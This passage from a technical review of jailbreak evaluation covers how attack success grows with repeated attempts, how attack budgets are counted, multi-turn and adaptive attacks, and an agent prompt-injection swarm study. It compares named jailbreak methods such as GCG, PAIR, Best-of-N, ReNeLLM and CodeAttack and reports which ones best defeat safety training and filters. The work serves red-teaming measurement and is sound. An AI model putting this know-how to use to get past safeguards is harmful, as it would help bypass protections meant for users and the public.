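The fitted values of α differed widely between attacks and between judges. Against GPT-4.1-mini, under the same judge, α was 0.37 for random text changes and 0.16 for ADV-LLM, an attack that uses a trained model to write the added text. The success rate of the random changes had overtaken ADV-LLM's by the 15th attempt. For random text changes against Llama 3.1 8B, α was 0.81 under one judge and 0.54 under the other. A fitted curve therefore describes one combination of goals, attack, target and judge.

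### A drifting exponent

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that there is no fixed exponent to find. The argument starts from a trap model, which physicists use to describe how glassy materials move between states by crossing energy barriers. Here a harmful response requires crossing a barrier with two parts. One part, A, belongs to the goal. The other, H, is random and differs for each altered version of the request. The chance that one response is harmful is approximately

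p = e^(−A − H/T),

where T is the sampling temperature.

Averaging this over versions of the request gives each goal an effective barrier of −log p, and these barriers roughly follow a bell curve across goals. Fewer goals then have an extremely small p than under a Beta distribution, so the surviving share of goals should fall more and more steeply on a logarithmic scale as attempts accumulate.

Biroli checked this on two small open models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 400 goals and 10,000 altered versions of each. On the 7B model, the local exponent (the slope of the curve at a given number of attempts) rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.89 at 3,000. Ten times as many attempts would cut the surviving share roughly in half at an exponent of 0.33, and by a factor of almost eight at 0.89. With a stricter judge, the exponent was lower but still rose, from 0.13 to 0.65.

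The drift affects forecasts. Biroli fitted all three models to at most 100 versions per goal and predicted the share of goals that would survive up to 10,000. On the 7B model with the stricter judge, the trap model's forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.07 on average, the Beta model's by 1.7 and the power law's by 1.6. If 10% of goals survived, a forecast off by a factor of 1.7 would be 17% or about 6%.

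A rising exponent would also explain why the earlier forecasts from the 2024 power law and the Beta model tended to be too low. But the evidence comes from models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and only the two Qwen models had the long runs. Most of the experiments also added random noise to the model's internal representation of the text, which an outside attacker can't do. Biroli found the same general structure with Best-of-N's letter changes, but tested them on only one model, with 100 versions per goal. Nobody knows yet whether the drift is equally strong in the largest models.

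### New versions and repeated responses

An attacker with a budget of 10,000 responses can sample one response to each of 10,000 versions of a request, or 100 responses to each of 100 versions. Biroli finds that these two approaches have different scaling exponents.

Suppose one version in ten works half the time and the other nine never work. An attacker who sends 20 different versions once each has a 5% chance on every attempt, and a 64% chance of at least one success. An attacker who picks one version and draws 20 responses to it has only about a 10% chance, because the choice of version almost entirely decides the result. In the trap model, each new version multiplies the chance that every attempt at a goal fails by the same factor, so that chance falls exponentially. With repeated responses to one version, it falls only as a power law, because many versions have a very small p. Schaeffer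 and colleagues gave the same explanation for whole lists of goals.

In 2024, Hughes and colleagues compared altered text requests with repeats of the unchanged request on three models, making 500 attempts at each goal. The altered requests had success rates between 3.5 and 22 times as high. When they sent a successful version again, only about 20% of the responses were harmful, so some of the successes had evidently depended on chance in the response as well as in the wording.

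### Goals that never succeed

A finite list of goals eventually distorts any curve. Once the attacker has made enough attempts to succeed on almost every goal, the share of goals not yet achieved depends on the single hardest one and falls exponentially, like the curve for any one goal. Biroli argues that this explains the switch from power-law to exponential growth that Halder and colleagues reported in 2026. The switch came later in larger random subsets of the 400 goals, which supports the argument.

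When this happens also depends on the judge. For the smaller Qwen model, it happened at about 110 attempts with a lenient judge and after more than 10,000 with a strict one. Much of that difference comes from the lenient judge's false positives, which accumulate with attempts. For the 20 hardest goals, a manual check of 97 responses that only the lenient judge had marked as successes found that two were harmful.

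*Depth, Not Breadth* ran into trouble with goals at the resistant end. It applied the Beta model to three open models defended by SAGE, under an attack that sent one fixed text per goal 100 times. Many goals never succeeded. An ordinary Beta distribution doesn't allow for goals with p exactly zero, so the researchers added a separate group of them to the model. Even then, the fitted curve missed the data it came from:

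| Target, defended by SAGE | Measured ASR@100 | Fitted ASR@100 | Projected ASR@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22% | 18.9% | 21.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 15% | 9.3% | 14.4% |

On all three targets, the projected success rate for 1,000 attempts is below the rate already measured at 100, which is impossible. The researchers attribute the failure to using one Beta distribution to describe two distinct groups of breakable goals, some that succeeded on nearly every attempt and a long tail that rarely did. They drew no conclusion about budgets above 100.

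The fitting method weakens this result against the Beta model. The researchers fitted their version by matching averages and spreads, whereas the original method finds the parameters that make the whole set of observed counts most likely. A better fitting procedure might have come closer to the measured rates. Still, any forecast should pass the check they used, since there is no reason to trust a curve's value at 1,000 attempts if it misses the measured rate at 100.

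### What an extrapolation can support

A forecast from 100 attempts to 1,000 seems reasonable when the goals, attack, target and judge stay the same, the attempts are independent and the fitted curve matches the measured part. Under those conditions, the Beta model was usually within a few percentage points of the true ASR. The model can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given ASR. From 200 attempts per goal, it predicted that three combinations would reach 95% after about 466, 382 and 197 attempts. The true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. That is accurate enough to help a developer decide whether to limit users to 50 attempts or 5,000.

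Future success is much harder to predict for goals that have never succeeded. If a goal fails 100 times in a row, the 95% upper limit on p, its chance of success per attempt, is about 0.03. Those failures are consistent with both a p of 0.03, which would make success within 1,000 attempts almost certain, and a p of zero, which would make it impossible.

Suppose 80 of 100 goals have succeeded after 100 attempts. If the other 20 each have p = 0.001, the expected ASR@1000 is about 93%. If they have p = 0, it is 80%. The first 100 attempts can barely distinguish these cases, because a goal with p = 0.001 has a 90% chance of producing no successes in 100 attempts. A statistical model's forecast will therefore depend heavily on the shape its designer chose for the distribution of p near zero.

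The same caution applies to claims about unlimited budgets. Hughes and colleagues suggested that Best-of-N might eventually succeed on any request, though they added that this needed testing at much larger N. Their power law does approach 100% as N grows, and so does the basic Beta model, but this follows from the formulas and would be true whatever data went into them. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* includes a variant in which a fraction π of goals can never succeed:

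ASR@N ≈ (1 − π) × (1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N⁻ᵅ).

This curve levels off at 1 − π. Choosing between the two versions requires either many more attempts at the goals that no attempt has yet achieved or an independent reason to think those goals are impossible, such as a filter that blocks every wording.

An extrapolation from one attack also doesn't apply to a different attack. The remaining goals are those on which one method of generating attempts has failed, and another method may have a high p on them.

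### When attempts are not independent

All of these formulas treat attempts at a goal as independent draws with the same p. Real attempts can violate this in either direction.

At one extreme, the attempts are copies. *Depth, Not Breadth* warns about this after an error in its own early experiments. The attack sent the same text every time, and the target ran at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. The 100 responses differed only because of small numerical effects in the serving software, so the supposed ASR@100 was close to a one-shot rate. Each response looked normal on its own, and the researchers found the problem only when they counted the distinct texts sent for each goal. They recommend dividing the number of distinct responses by the number of attempts. After they raised the temperature to 1.0, this ratio was at least 0.97 in their main experiments. A low ratio can also have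 a harmless cause, such as a filter that always returns the same refusal.

A defence can make attempts dependent even when the responses vary. The fixed attack texts for 86 of the 100 goals never got past the LlamaGuard-3 classifier in 100 attempts, those for 10 goals got past it every time, and only four goals had mixed results. For most goals, every later attempt therefore had the same result as the first.

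Attackers who learn break the assumption in the other direction, because p changes from one attempt to the next. If pₜ is the chance of success on attempt t, given that all earlier attempts failed, the formula becomes

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ).

Suppose an attacker starts with a 1% chance of success and gains one percentage point after each failure. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is then 43%, compared with 10% if the chance stayed at 1% per attempt. A curve fitted to the first few attempts would miss most of this increase, since it comes from what the attacker learns later. Learning can also stall, and an attacker who keeps refining a bad idea may be little more likely to succeed in 50 attempts than in one.

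In *BrowseSafe++*, the attack success rate against Kimi K2 rose from 0.6% with fixed injections to 95% when the attacker could revise them over 64 attempts. If each task had kept a fixed chance of success per attempt, averaging 0.6% across tasks, 64 independent attempts would have raised the rate to at most 1 − 0.994⁶⁴, or 32%. The revised injections must therefore have been much better than the fixed ones.

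Biroli explicitly excludes attacks that improve step by step, such as GCG and PAIR, and the Beta formula doesn't cover them. Estimating ASR@k from random subsets of recorded attempts also fails for these attacks, because a learning attacker's 50th attempt is not interchangeable with its first. Separate runs can be independent, so to measure ASR@64 for such an attacker, a tester has to let it make all 64 attempts, then repeat the whole run from scratch to find out how much of the result was luck.

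## What a budget counts

An attacker with a budget of "100 queries" might send the target 100 separate requests, hold 100 conversations with it, or run 100 steps of a search that tries thousands of candidate texts. Published studies differ similarly. Work by He and colleagues counts every response that the target generates. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for testing attacks, counts forward passes, which are single runs of a text through the model. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives each attack a "query budget" of ten steps per goal. In one step, a template attack sends one request, while GCG tests 128 candidate strings and then generates one response, so its ten queries include 1,280 tests. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports the attack success rate for a single attempt (ASR@1), but each attempt is a conversation of up to six turns and can therefore take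 six responses.

Each unit records one kind of cost and leaves out others:

| Unit | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Target calls | How often the attacker has to approach the target | Searching done elsewhere, and the length of each response |
| Attacker calls | The work of helper models that write attacks | The size of the helper, and attacks that have none |
| Judge calls | The cost of checking whether an attempt worked | Whether a real attacker would need a model to check |
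| Computation | The total work of all the models | Rate limits and bans |
| Money | What the attacker pays | The risk of getting caught |
| Elapsed time | Whether the attack finishes before a deadline | Differences in hardware |
| Turns | The length of one conversation | Retries and abandoned conversations |
| Restarts | The number of fresh starts | How long each one lasted |
| Flagged calls | The risk of losing an account | The cost of all the other calls |

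None of these units includes the hours people spend inventing attacks. A tester who only wants to know whether a defence can be broken may set no limit, but comparing two attacks requires one. The choice of unit can determine which attack does better.

### Eleven attacks under one limit

In August 2026, He and colleagues compared 11 attacks, measuring the query budget in target calls. Each attack could draw at most 100 responses per goal from each of five models and stopped at its first success. Refusals, responses that a filter blocked and responses from a warm-up phase all counted toward the limit. A batch of ten responses counted as ten calls.

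Against Llama 3.1 8B, with 200 goals from HarmBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, TAP led Best-of-N by 60.5% to 43.5% at five calls per goal. At 100 calls it trailed by 91.5% to 96.0%. The early gap is 34 goals and the late one only nine, so this target alone is thin evidence that Best-of-N is the better attack at 100 calls. The averages over all five models, on a second list of 100 requests, show the same reversal with a wider final gap:

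| Target calls per goal | ReNeLLM | TAP | Best-of-N | Rainbow Teaming | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4% | 16.4% | 9.2% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 83.8% | 36.4% | 27.2% | 24.4% | 29.8% |
| 10 | 92.4% | 45.2% | 38.4% | 33.4% | 36.8% |
| 30 | 97.8% | 59.6% | 59.6% | 55.0% | 43.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 71.6% | 78.6% | 77.2% | 54.4% |

ReNeLLM uses a helper model to reword the request, then places it inside a made-up scenario. Rainbow Teaming builds a varied collection of attack texts and applies what it has learned to new goals. Among the eight attacks that keep producing new texts, PAIR ranks last at one call, third at five and sixth at 100.

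Fixed templates did well with few calls. One template from CodeAttack, which presents the request as a programming task, succeeded on 62% of goals against Llama 3.1 8B in one call. PAIR and Best-of-N were below that after ten calls. All eight CodeAttack templates together averaged 90.7% across the five models. The method has no use for a ninth call, which would repeat an earlier text.

The ranking changes again on newer models. With 20 calls per goal and a different judge, ReNeLLM reached 54% on Gemini 3.1 Pro and TAP 12%, but on Claude Sonnet 4.6 TAP reached 43% and ReNeLLM 21%. The eight CodeAttack templates reached 11% on both models. ReNeLLM's large lead in the table comes from tests on five older models and may not hold on newer ones.

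Small differences in these results may be due to chance. He et al. resampled the list of goals 2,000 times and found that the general shape of the curves held, although some attacks had overlapping margins of error at particular budgets. Resampling the goals doesn't account for randomness in the attacks themselves. For example, two sets of results differ only in the helper model, which Best-of-N doesn't use, yet its success rate on the open model gpt-oss-20b is 92.0% in one and 85.5% in the other.

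### Calls to the target and calls to a helper

He and colleagues give three reasons for using target calls as the main unit. Every attack of this type has to call the target, while only some use helpers. Providers limit how many requests a user can send and may suspend accounts that keep sending harmful ones. And anyone can count responses, even from a closed model.

An attack can save target calls by doing more work beforehand. ReNeLLM's helper rewrites the request, and a filter checks that the new version still reads as harmful. If it doesn't, the helper tries again, up to ten times, and the target sees none of this. He and colleagues recorded how many calls of each kind the attacks needed against Llama 3.1 8B:

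| Attack | Target-call limit to reach 60% | Average attacker calls | Target-call limit to reach 90% | Average attacker calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 1 | 17.5 | 4 | 30.3 |
| TAP | 8 | 16.6 | 89 | 58.5 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 11 | 7.5 | 82 | 20.0 |
| PAIR | 13 | 7.1 | not reached | – |

At 60%, switching from any of these attacks to another saves calls of one kind and costs more of the other. At 90%, TAP is worse than ReNeLLM on both counts. (The calls to ReNeLLM's filter appear in neither column.)

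In the two columns for 60%, the target figure is a limit, while the attacker figure is an average that includes goals on which the attack succeeded early. PAIR makes one helper call for each target call, so with a limit of 13 it probably averaged about seven of each. ReNeLLM used one target call and 17.5 helper calls, so it is the cheaper attack only if a target call costs more than about 1.7 times as much as a helper call. That could easily be true of an expensive commercial target, but it would not be true if the target and helper were of similar size and both ran on the attacker's own computer.

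The size of the trade-off also varies. Against the larger Llama 3.1 70B, with a different attacker model and list of goals, ReNeLLM reached 60% success with one target call and 3.83 attacker calls. PAIR needed a limit of seven target calls to reach that rate, and it still used 3.79 attacker calls, almost as many as ReNeLLM.

He and colleagues acknowledge that counting target calls leaves out the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), the price of a call and the labour of writing templates. Leaving out tokens matters even within their own experiment, where reasoning models could generate up to 3,072 tokens per call and the others up to 1,024. Their protocol also doesn't yet cover attacks that take several turns.

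### Counting computation

Ehghaghi and colleagues instead add up floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications that a model performs. Running a text of L tokens through a model with N parameters takes about 2 × N × L of them. With one term for each model involved, a single step costs:

- Templates: 2 × N(target) × L(response) + 2 × N(judge) × L(judge's input)
- PAIR: the same, plus 2 × N(helper) × L(helper's text)
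- GCG: the template cost, plus 131 × 2 × N(target) × L(request and added string)

The 131 in GCG's formula stands for the 128 candidate strings plus three more passes' worth of work to calculate the gradient.

If the target and the judge each have 8 billion parameters, generating a 250-token response takes about 4 trillion FLOPs (4 TFLOPs), and judging it takes another 32 TFLOPs because the judge reads about 2,000 tokens. A GCG step also includes a search, which adds about 210 TFLOPs if the request and string total 100 tokens. So one GCG step takes about seven times as much compute as one template attempt, although both count as one query.

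In this example, the judge uses eight-ninths of the budget for a template attempt. A tester who wants to measure the attacker's effort has to decide whether to count the judge. An automated attack that stops at its first success needs some way to recognise success, but a person running a few templates could read the replies. Leaving the judge out would make the budget for templates look far smaller relative to GCG's.

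The published totals are lower than these formulas imply. A single template attempt on an 8-billion-parameter model should take more than 30 TFLOPs, but the reported figure for reaching half the goals on one such model is 9.2 TFLOPs. GCG's figure for that model is too low by a similar factor, so the ratios between attacks are probably more reliable than the absolute numbers.

To compare attacks, Ehghaghi and colleagues draw a risk-compute curve. For each step limit from one to ten, they plot the average computation used per goal against the share of goals achieved. Goals achieved early use less computation because the attack stops once it succeeds. The compute to 50% risk is the average computation per goal at the first limit where the attack achieves at least half the goals. If it doesn't achieve half within ten steps, the value is infinite.

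One of their targets was Tulu3-DPO, an 8-billion-parameter open model taken from the middle of its developers' training process, after a stage that used preferences between pairs of answers. On the HarmBench goals, the results were:

| Attack on Tulu3-DPO | ASR after 10 steps | Compute to 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 67% | 40.9 TFLOPs |
| PAIR | 75% | 79.9 TFLOPs |
| GCG | 52% | 521.2 TFLOPs |

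PAIR achieves more goals than templates in ten steps but needs about twice as much computation to reach half of them. An attacker who wants one particular result and has time might still prefer PAIR, while one who will accept any result that takes little computation would start with templates. GCG looks worse than both, but it ran for only ten steps here and usually takes 500.

The same test on Qwen3-4B and a version with extra safety training, Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, gives an order that depends on the attack:

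| Attack | ASR, original | ASR, safety-trained | Compute to 50%, original | Compute to 50%, safety-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 86% | 83% | 21.2 TFLOPs | 24.5 TFLOPs |
| PAIR | 98% | 75% | 31.3 TFLOPs | 44.8 TFLOPs |
| GCG | 36% | 67% | not reached | 189.0 TFLOPs |

Safety training helped against PAIR and slightly against templates, but the safety-trained model was much weaker against GCG. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to the training, which used attacks written in ordinary language, whereas GCG produces strings that don't resemble human writing. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. The success rates alone also show the reversal. The computation adds more for PAIR, where the two curves cross, with the original model more resistant at small budgets and the safety-trained model more resistant at larger ones.

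FLOPs are awkward for comparing models of different sizes, because each pass through a larger model takes more of them. GCG's compute to 50% risk rose from 20 TFLOPs on the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to about 400 on the 7-billion-parameter version. The larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each pass takes about 15 times as much compute even if the model is just as easy to attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues interpret the twentyfold increase as greater resistance, which is partly right, since GCG's success rate after ten steps also fell from 99% to 73%. Beyer and colleagues divide FLOPs by the number of parameters when they compare models, which removes most of the effect of model size.

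### Whether one scale is enough

Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that FLOPs are a property of the attack itself, because the number of operations, unlike the running time, does not depend on the chip or the software. FLOPs also put gradient steps, helper calls and target calls on a common scale, and can be converted into energy, hours of computer time or dollars.

He and colleagues object that a common scale adds together resources an attacker can't exchange for one another. Spare computing power won't restore a suspended account, and two attacks with equal FLOPs can send the target very different numbers of requests. Calculating FLOPs also requires details of the target that developers of closed models generally don't publish.

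The objection seems right for a model that people can reach only through a provider. The conversion into dollars is also doubtful there, because the attacker pays the provider's price for a response regardless of how much computation it took. Computation is the better measure for an open model on the attacker's own computer, because nobody is monitoring the requests. The choice of measure therefore depends on the threat model, and it can change which attack comes out ahead. ReNeLLM beats PAIR on target calls against Llama 3.1 8B, but PAIR would probably beat ReNeLLM on FLOPs with a helper of about the same size and texts of similar length.

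Elapsed time is harder to defend as a basis for comparison. BEAST, an attack that builds an added string word by word, originally had a one-minute limit. A faster chip fits more searching into that minute, which raises the same method's success rate. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) judged that the limit made BEAST impossible to compare with other attacks. They replaced it with a more consistent rule that let the attack use more computation, and reported total FLOPs for every method. Time matters to an attacker with a deadline, such as one who expects the provider to fix a weakness within days, but the tester then has to specify the hardware too.

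### Finding an attack and using it

A single total, in any unit, combines the effort of finding a text that works with the effort of using it. *AdversariaLLM* records target queries, elapsed time and FLOPs, and divides each between finding the text and drawing responses. Best-of-N uses almost all of its budget to draw responses, while GCG uses almost all of its budget to find the text. Only one of the four other testing frameworks that *AdversariaLLM* examined tracked any kind of budget, and it tracked only the running time of a whole test.

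Beyer and colleagues measured how uneven the split can be. They compared one step of searching with drawing one more response of 256 tokens from a text the attacker already had:

| Attack | Computation for one search step, in responses |
|---|---|
| PAIR | 35 |
| BEAST | 45 |
| GCG | 92 |
| AutoDAN | 322 |
| REINFORCE-GCG | 392 |

AutoDAN evolves new attack texts from old ones, and REINFORCE-GCG is a version of GCG that learns from a judge's scores. With its usual settings, GCG spends less than 0.01% of its computation on the single response at the end. PAIR's figure is for a 13-billion-parameter helper paired with an 8-billion-parameter target. One step of PAIR is only a helper call and a target call, so the figure shows how much a count of calls can leave out.

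Beyer and colleagues matched the original attacks' results with as little as one-hundredth of the computation by stopping the search earlier and drawing more responses, usually best set between 100 and 200. They also drew 50 responses to the text from each stage of the search. Only GCG, and to a lesser extent PAIR, had clearly better texts at the end than at the start. AutoDAN had less room to improve because it begins with templates that already work well on some models. Much of the apparent improvement from searching in the other methods may therefore come from the responses they draw along the way.

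An attacker can reduce computation by making more calls to the target. Replacing a long search with 150 responses uses far less computing power but sends a hosted target 150 requests instead of one. An attacker can also do the reverse by searching on a small open model and sending the target only the result, so that the target's operator sees none of the search. Ehghaghi and colleagues tried this with strings that GCG found on a model with 0.5 billion parameters. The strings succeeded on 15% of goals against Qwen3-8B, and the rate rose quickly and then levelled off.

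The number of units a search uses per goal also depends on how often the attacker reuses its result. Suppose one method uses 10,000 units to find a text that works on any goal, then one more unit for each goal. Another method needs no search but uses 50 units per goal. The first method uses about 200 times as many units as the second for one goal, the same number at about 204 goals, and only 11 units per goal for 1,000 goals. A per-goal budget doesn't show this effect of reuse. It also favors attacks that start from finished templates. He and colleagues count an attack's own exploratory calls to the target, but they don't count any testing that went into CodeAttack's eight ready-made templates.

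### Turns, retries and restarts

Some attacks spread the request over a conversation, beginning with harmless questions and moving gradually towards the goal. A turn is one message and the target's reply. If a reply is unhelpful, the attacker may go back and reword the last message (a retry) or abandon the conversation and begin another (a restart). Each retry or restart takes at least one more call to the target, and a late turn uses more tokens than an early one because the model has to process the conversation so far. With 300 tokens per turn, the tenth turn starts with 2,700 tokens of history.

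Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, tested how much of these attacks' success comes from the extra chances. They ran five conversational attacks on 159 HarmBench goals with each attack's original settings, which allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target. Then they ran them again with at most ten exchanges, three retries per turn and no restarts. The results for GPT-5 were:

| Attack | Original budget, attack's own judge | Limited budget, attack's own judge | Limited budget, three judges agree |
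|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |

The success rates of Chain of Attack, X-Teaming and ActorBreaker fell by 20 to 35 percentage points when the budget shrank. All three rely on retrying. Chain of Attack backs up repeatedly, X-Teaming restarts with a new plan, and ActorBreaker switches to a different line of questioning. ActorBreaker lost more than half of its successes across GPT-5 and three other targets. Crescendo follows one general plan and adapts each message to the last reply, and its success rate changed very little. Its rate on GPT-4o rose by five percentage points, but that is only eight goals out of 159 and probably due to chance.

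The budget explains only part of the original ranking. Foot-in-the-Door kept most of its success with fewer exchanges, then lost nearly all of it when the other judges had to agree. With equal budgets and judging, X-Teaming and Crescendo led on GPT-5, while the two attacks with the highest original scores came third and last. Crescendo was first on the other three targets.

The smaller budget changed the number of exchanges, the retries and the restarts at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Banning restarts also hurts attacks designed around them more than other attacks. An attacker limited to 50 exchanges could reasonably split them into five short conversations instead of one long one.

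An attack's method still affects its success rate when budgets are equal. Zhang and colleagues split each attack into parts and swapped them one at a time, starting from Crescendo. Replacing the part that writes the messages lowered the success rate substantially, while changing how the attack revises failed messages, or when it retries and stops, had moderate effects. They then combined Crescendo's message writing with X-Teaming's rules for revising and retrying. The combination beat both original attacks on 19 of 21 targets, and extra attempts can't explain the improvement because the budget was controlled.

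The same study also compared the attackers over complete reruns. X-Teaming's message writer received a different prepared plan for each run, while Crescendo's kept the same general plan and relied on randomness to vary the conversation. Crescendo's writer reached a high success rate within the first few runs, so a comparison after one run would have favoured it. X-Teaming's writer improved more slowly, but after many runs the two were roughly level.

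### When some calls cost more than others

A budget of 100 target calls treats a harmless question and a request that gets the attacker's account suspended as equal. Researchers who study attacks on image filters have dealt with this problem in more detail. In those attacks, someone wants to post a forbidden picture and keeps making small changes to it, using the filter's decisions as a guide, until the filter lets it through. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, point out that a query the filter flags can cost much more than one it accepts. They write the total as

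cost = Q(total) × c₀ + Q(flagged) × c(flagged),

where Q(total) is the number of all queries, c₀ is the basic cost of each and c(flagged) is the extra cost of a flag.

Existing attacks were not designed to limit flagged queries. Debenedetti and colleagues ran five of them on a standard image classifier and counted a query as flagged whenever the classifier still recognised the original subject. Between 50% and 84% of the queries were flagged. An ordinary search for the boundary repeatedly halves the interval, which takes few queries, but about half of them are flagged. The researchers then designed versions that approach the boundary from the unflagged side in small steps, which takes more queries but may get only one flagged.

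On a commercial detector of sexual images, the original attack needed 225 queries, of which the detector flagged 172. The cautious version needed 311, of which 79 were flagged. The original is better by total queries, but if a platform restricts an account after seven violations, as Meta's published policy suggested, the original uses up 25 accounts and the cautious version 12. The cautious version draws 93 fewer flags but needs 86 more queries, so it does better under the formula whenever the added weight of a flag is more than about 0.92 times the weight of an ordinary query.

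That is a low bar, but the same idea worked less well for another group of attacks, which try to keep the overall change to the picture small. The most cautious version cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 but needed 350 to 1,420 times as many queries in total. This is worthwhile only if a flagged query costs roughly 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one. Debenedetti and colleagues guessed from the published rules of Facebook and Twitter that the real ratio is between 1,000 and 10,000. Since the ratio varies between platforms, they recommend reporting both total and flagged queries so that readers can apply their own costs.

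Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, reply that accepted queries also add up. One of the cautious attacks made about a million accepted queries for every 100 flagged ones. If a site closes an account after ten violations, those flags use up ten accounts. But if the site also limits each account to 2,400 posts a day, and the attacker opens a new account whenever one reaches that limit, the accepted queries use up about 400. Salmani and colleagues let the attacker choose how much a flagged query counts relative to an accepted one, and they adjust the search to that ratio. When both count equally, their method reduces to the usual halving search. As flagged queries count for more, it takes smaller steps. In some settings, it cut the weighted query total by up to 40% compared with earlier attacks.

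These numbers come from image filters and will be different for a chatbot or an agent, but the accounting problem is the same. He and colleagues count a refusal, a blocked response and a harmless answer as one target call each, and their comparison of the 11 attacks doesn't count flagged calls separately. Best-of-N might do worse on such a count than its 78.6% suggests, because every altered version still states the goal fairly openly. If a provider flagged each version and closed accounts after ten flags, an attacker would lose ten accounts in a failed run of 100 calls.

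## Attackers that adapt to the defence

Two attackers can have equal budgets in every unit and still get very different results. A budget limits how many attempts an attacker makes, but an attacker who knows how a filter works, or who learns something from each refusal, will make better attempts.

An attack method is a rule for producing the text of attempt t:

aₜ = π(x, K, hₜ₋₁)

Here x is the goal, K is what the attacker knows about the target, hₜ₋₁ is what the attacker has observed in the attempts so far, and π is the method that turns all this into the next text. A static attack uses only x. The budget limits how large t can get, and four other things can vary while it stays fixed:

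- Feedback is what the attacker adds to h after each attempt. It may be a bare yes or no, a refusal with a reason, or the target's full reasoning.
- Knowledge of the defence, K, ranges from nothing to the complete design.
- Access determines what the attacker can observe or calculate. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish attackers who have the model's weights, attackers who see its output scores (such as the probability of each word), and attackers who see only the text it generates.
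- Freedom to choose the method means that the attacker can pick or redesign π after seeing the defence.

Researchers define "adaptive" differently. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how it works. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) instead distinguishes attackers by whether they use feedback from the target. Its static attacker never queries the target, but may know every technical detail of the defence except secret credentials. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) also uses feedback as the criterion, and calls a method dynamic if it repeatedly queries the target and changes the attack according to the results. PAIR, which rewrites a request after each reply,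 is dynamic in this sense. But a researcher who runs PAIR unchanged against a new defence has not adapted the method to that defence.

### Four attackers with ten target calls

Suppose a target applies three checks in order. Each check tests a different feature of the request and accepts only one of that feature's four possible versions, so only one of the 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations gets through. When the target refuses a request, it reports which check the request failed.

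| Attacker | Success with one call | Success within ten calls |
|---|---|---|
| Tries combinations in random order and ignores the refusals | 1.6% | 16% |
| Reads the refusals | 1.6% | 100% |
| Knows what each check lets through | 100% | 100% |
| Has a private copy of the checks | 100% | 100% |

The attacker who reads the refusals can solve one check at a time. Each check takes at most three wrong guesses, so this attacker finds the right combination by the tenth call at the latest. If the target gave the same refusal every time, this attacker would do no better than the one who ignores refusals. The attacker with a private copy can test all 64 combinations on it before calling the target.

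Real experiments show the same kind of effect. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a team at Google DeepMind tested 100 scenarios in which an agent carries out a user's task with various tools. The attacker places text in the result of the last tool call and succeeds if the agent then makes a particular unrelated tool call. Sixteen copies of an attacking model search for a text that works, and they can share notes and see each other's best candidates. The researchers turned off the defences outside the target model and compared success within the first 150 queries per scenario:

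| What the researchers changed | Target | ASR@150 before | ASR@150 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking model, from Gemini 3.6 Flash to Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 69% |
| Learning from earlier scenarios, from off to on | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 65% | 95% |
| Target's reasoning, from hidden to visible | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 39% |

The stronger attacking model made better use of the same feedback. It consulted the shared list of best candidates more often and was better at making the unwanted tool call look like part of the user's task. It may also have used more computation per query, so the comparison equalises only the number of target calls. Seeing the target's reasoning helped less consistently, adding between 2 and 12 percentage points across four targets.

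With learning on, the attacker started with no stored strategies and added a new one whenever an attack succeeded. Each agent could test 20 candidates, so the attacker could make up to 320 queries per scenario. By the 100th scenario, it could have drawn on results from more than 30,000 earlier queries, none of which count towards the 150.

### Lessons from image classifiers

Researchers distrusted static tests well before chatbots became common. An adversarial example is an image with small changes, often invisible to a person, that make a classifier mislabel it. The usual measure of a defence is robust accuracy, the share of images the classifier still labels correctly under attack, so a more successful attack gives a lower number. Most attacks use the classifier's gradients to find the changes that most increase its error.

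Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven worked by making the gradients useless, for instance by adding randomness or a step that has no gradient. Images that fooled the classifier still existed, but standard attacks could no longer find them. The researchers designed attacks to get around this, and broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. The other two defences trained the classifier on adversarial examples, and the researchers could not push their accuracy below what had been claimed.

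One of the broken defences resized and padded each image at random. Its creators had tested an attack on a small set of fixed resizings, which left accuracy at 32.8%. They dismissed an attack on a larger set as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradients over many random resizings and reduced accuracy to zero.

Researchers then began to test their own defences against adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, report that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They examined 13 recent defences, most of which had already faced some kind of adaptive attack, and reduced the accuracy of all 13 to well below what had been claimed.

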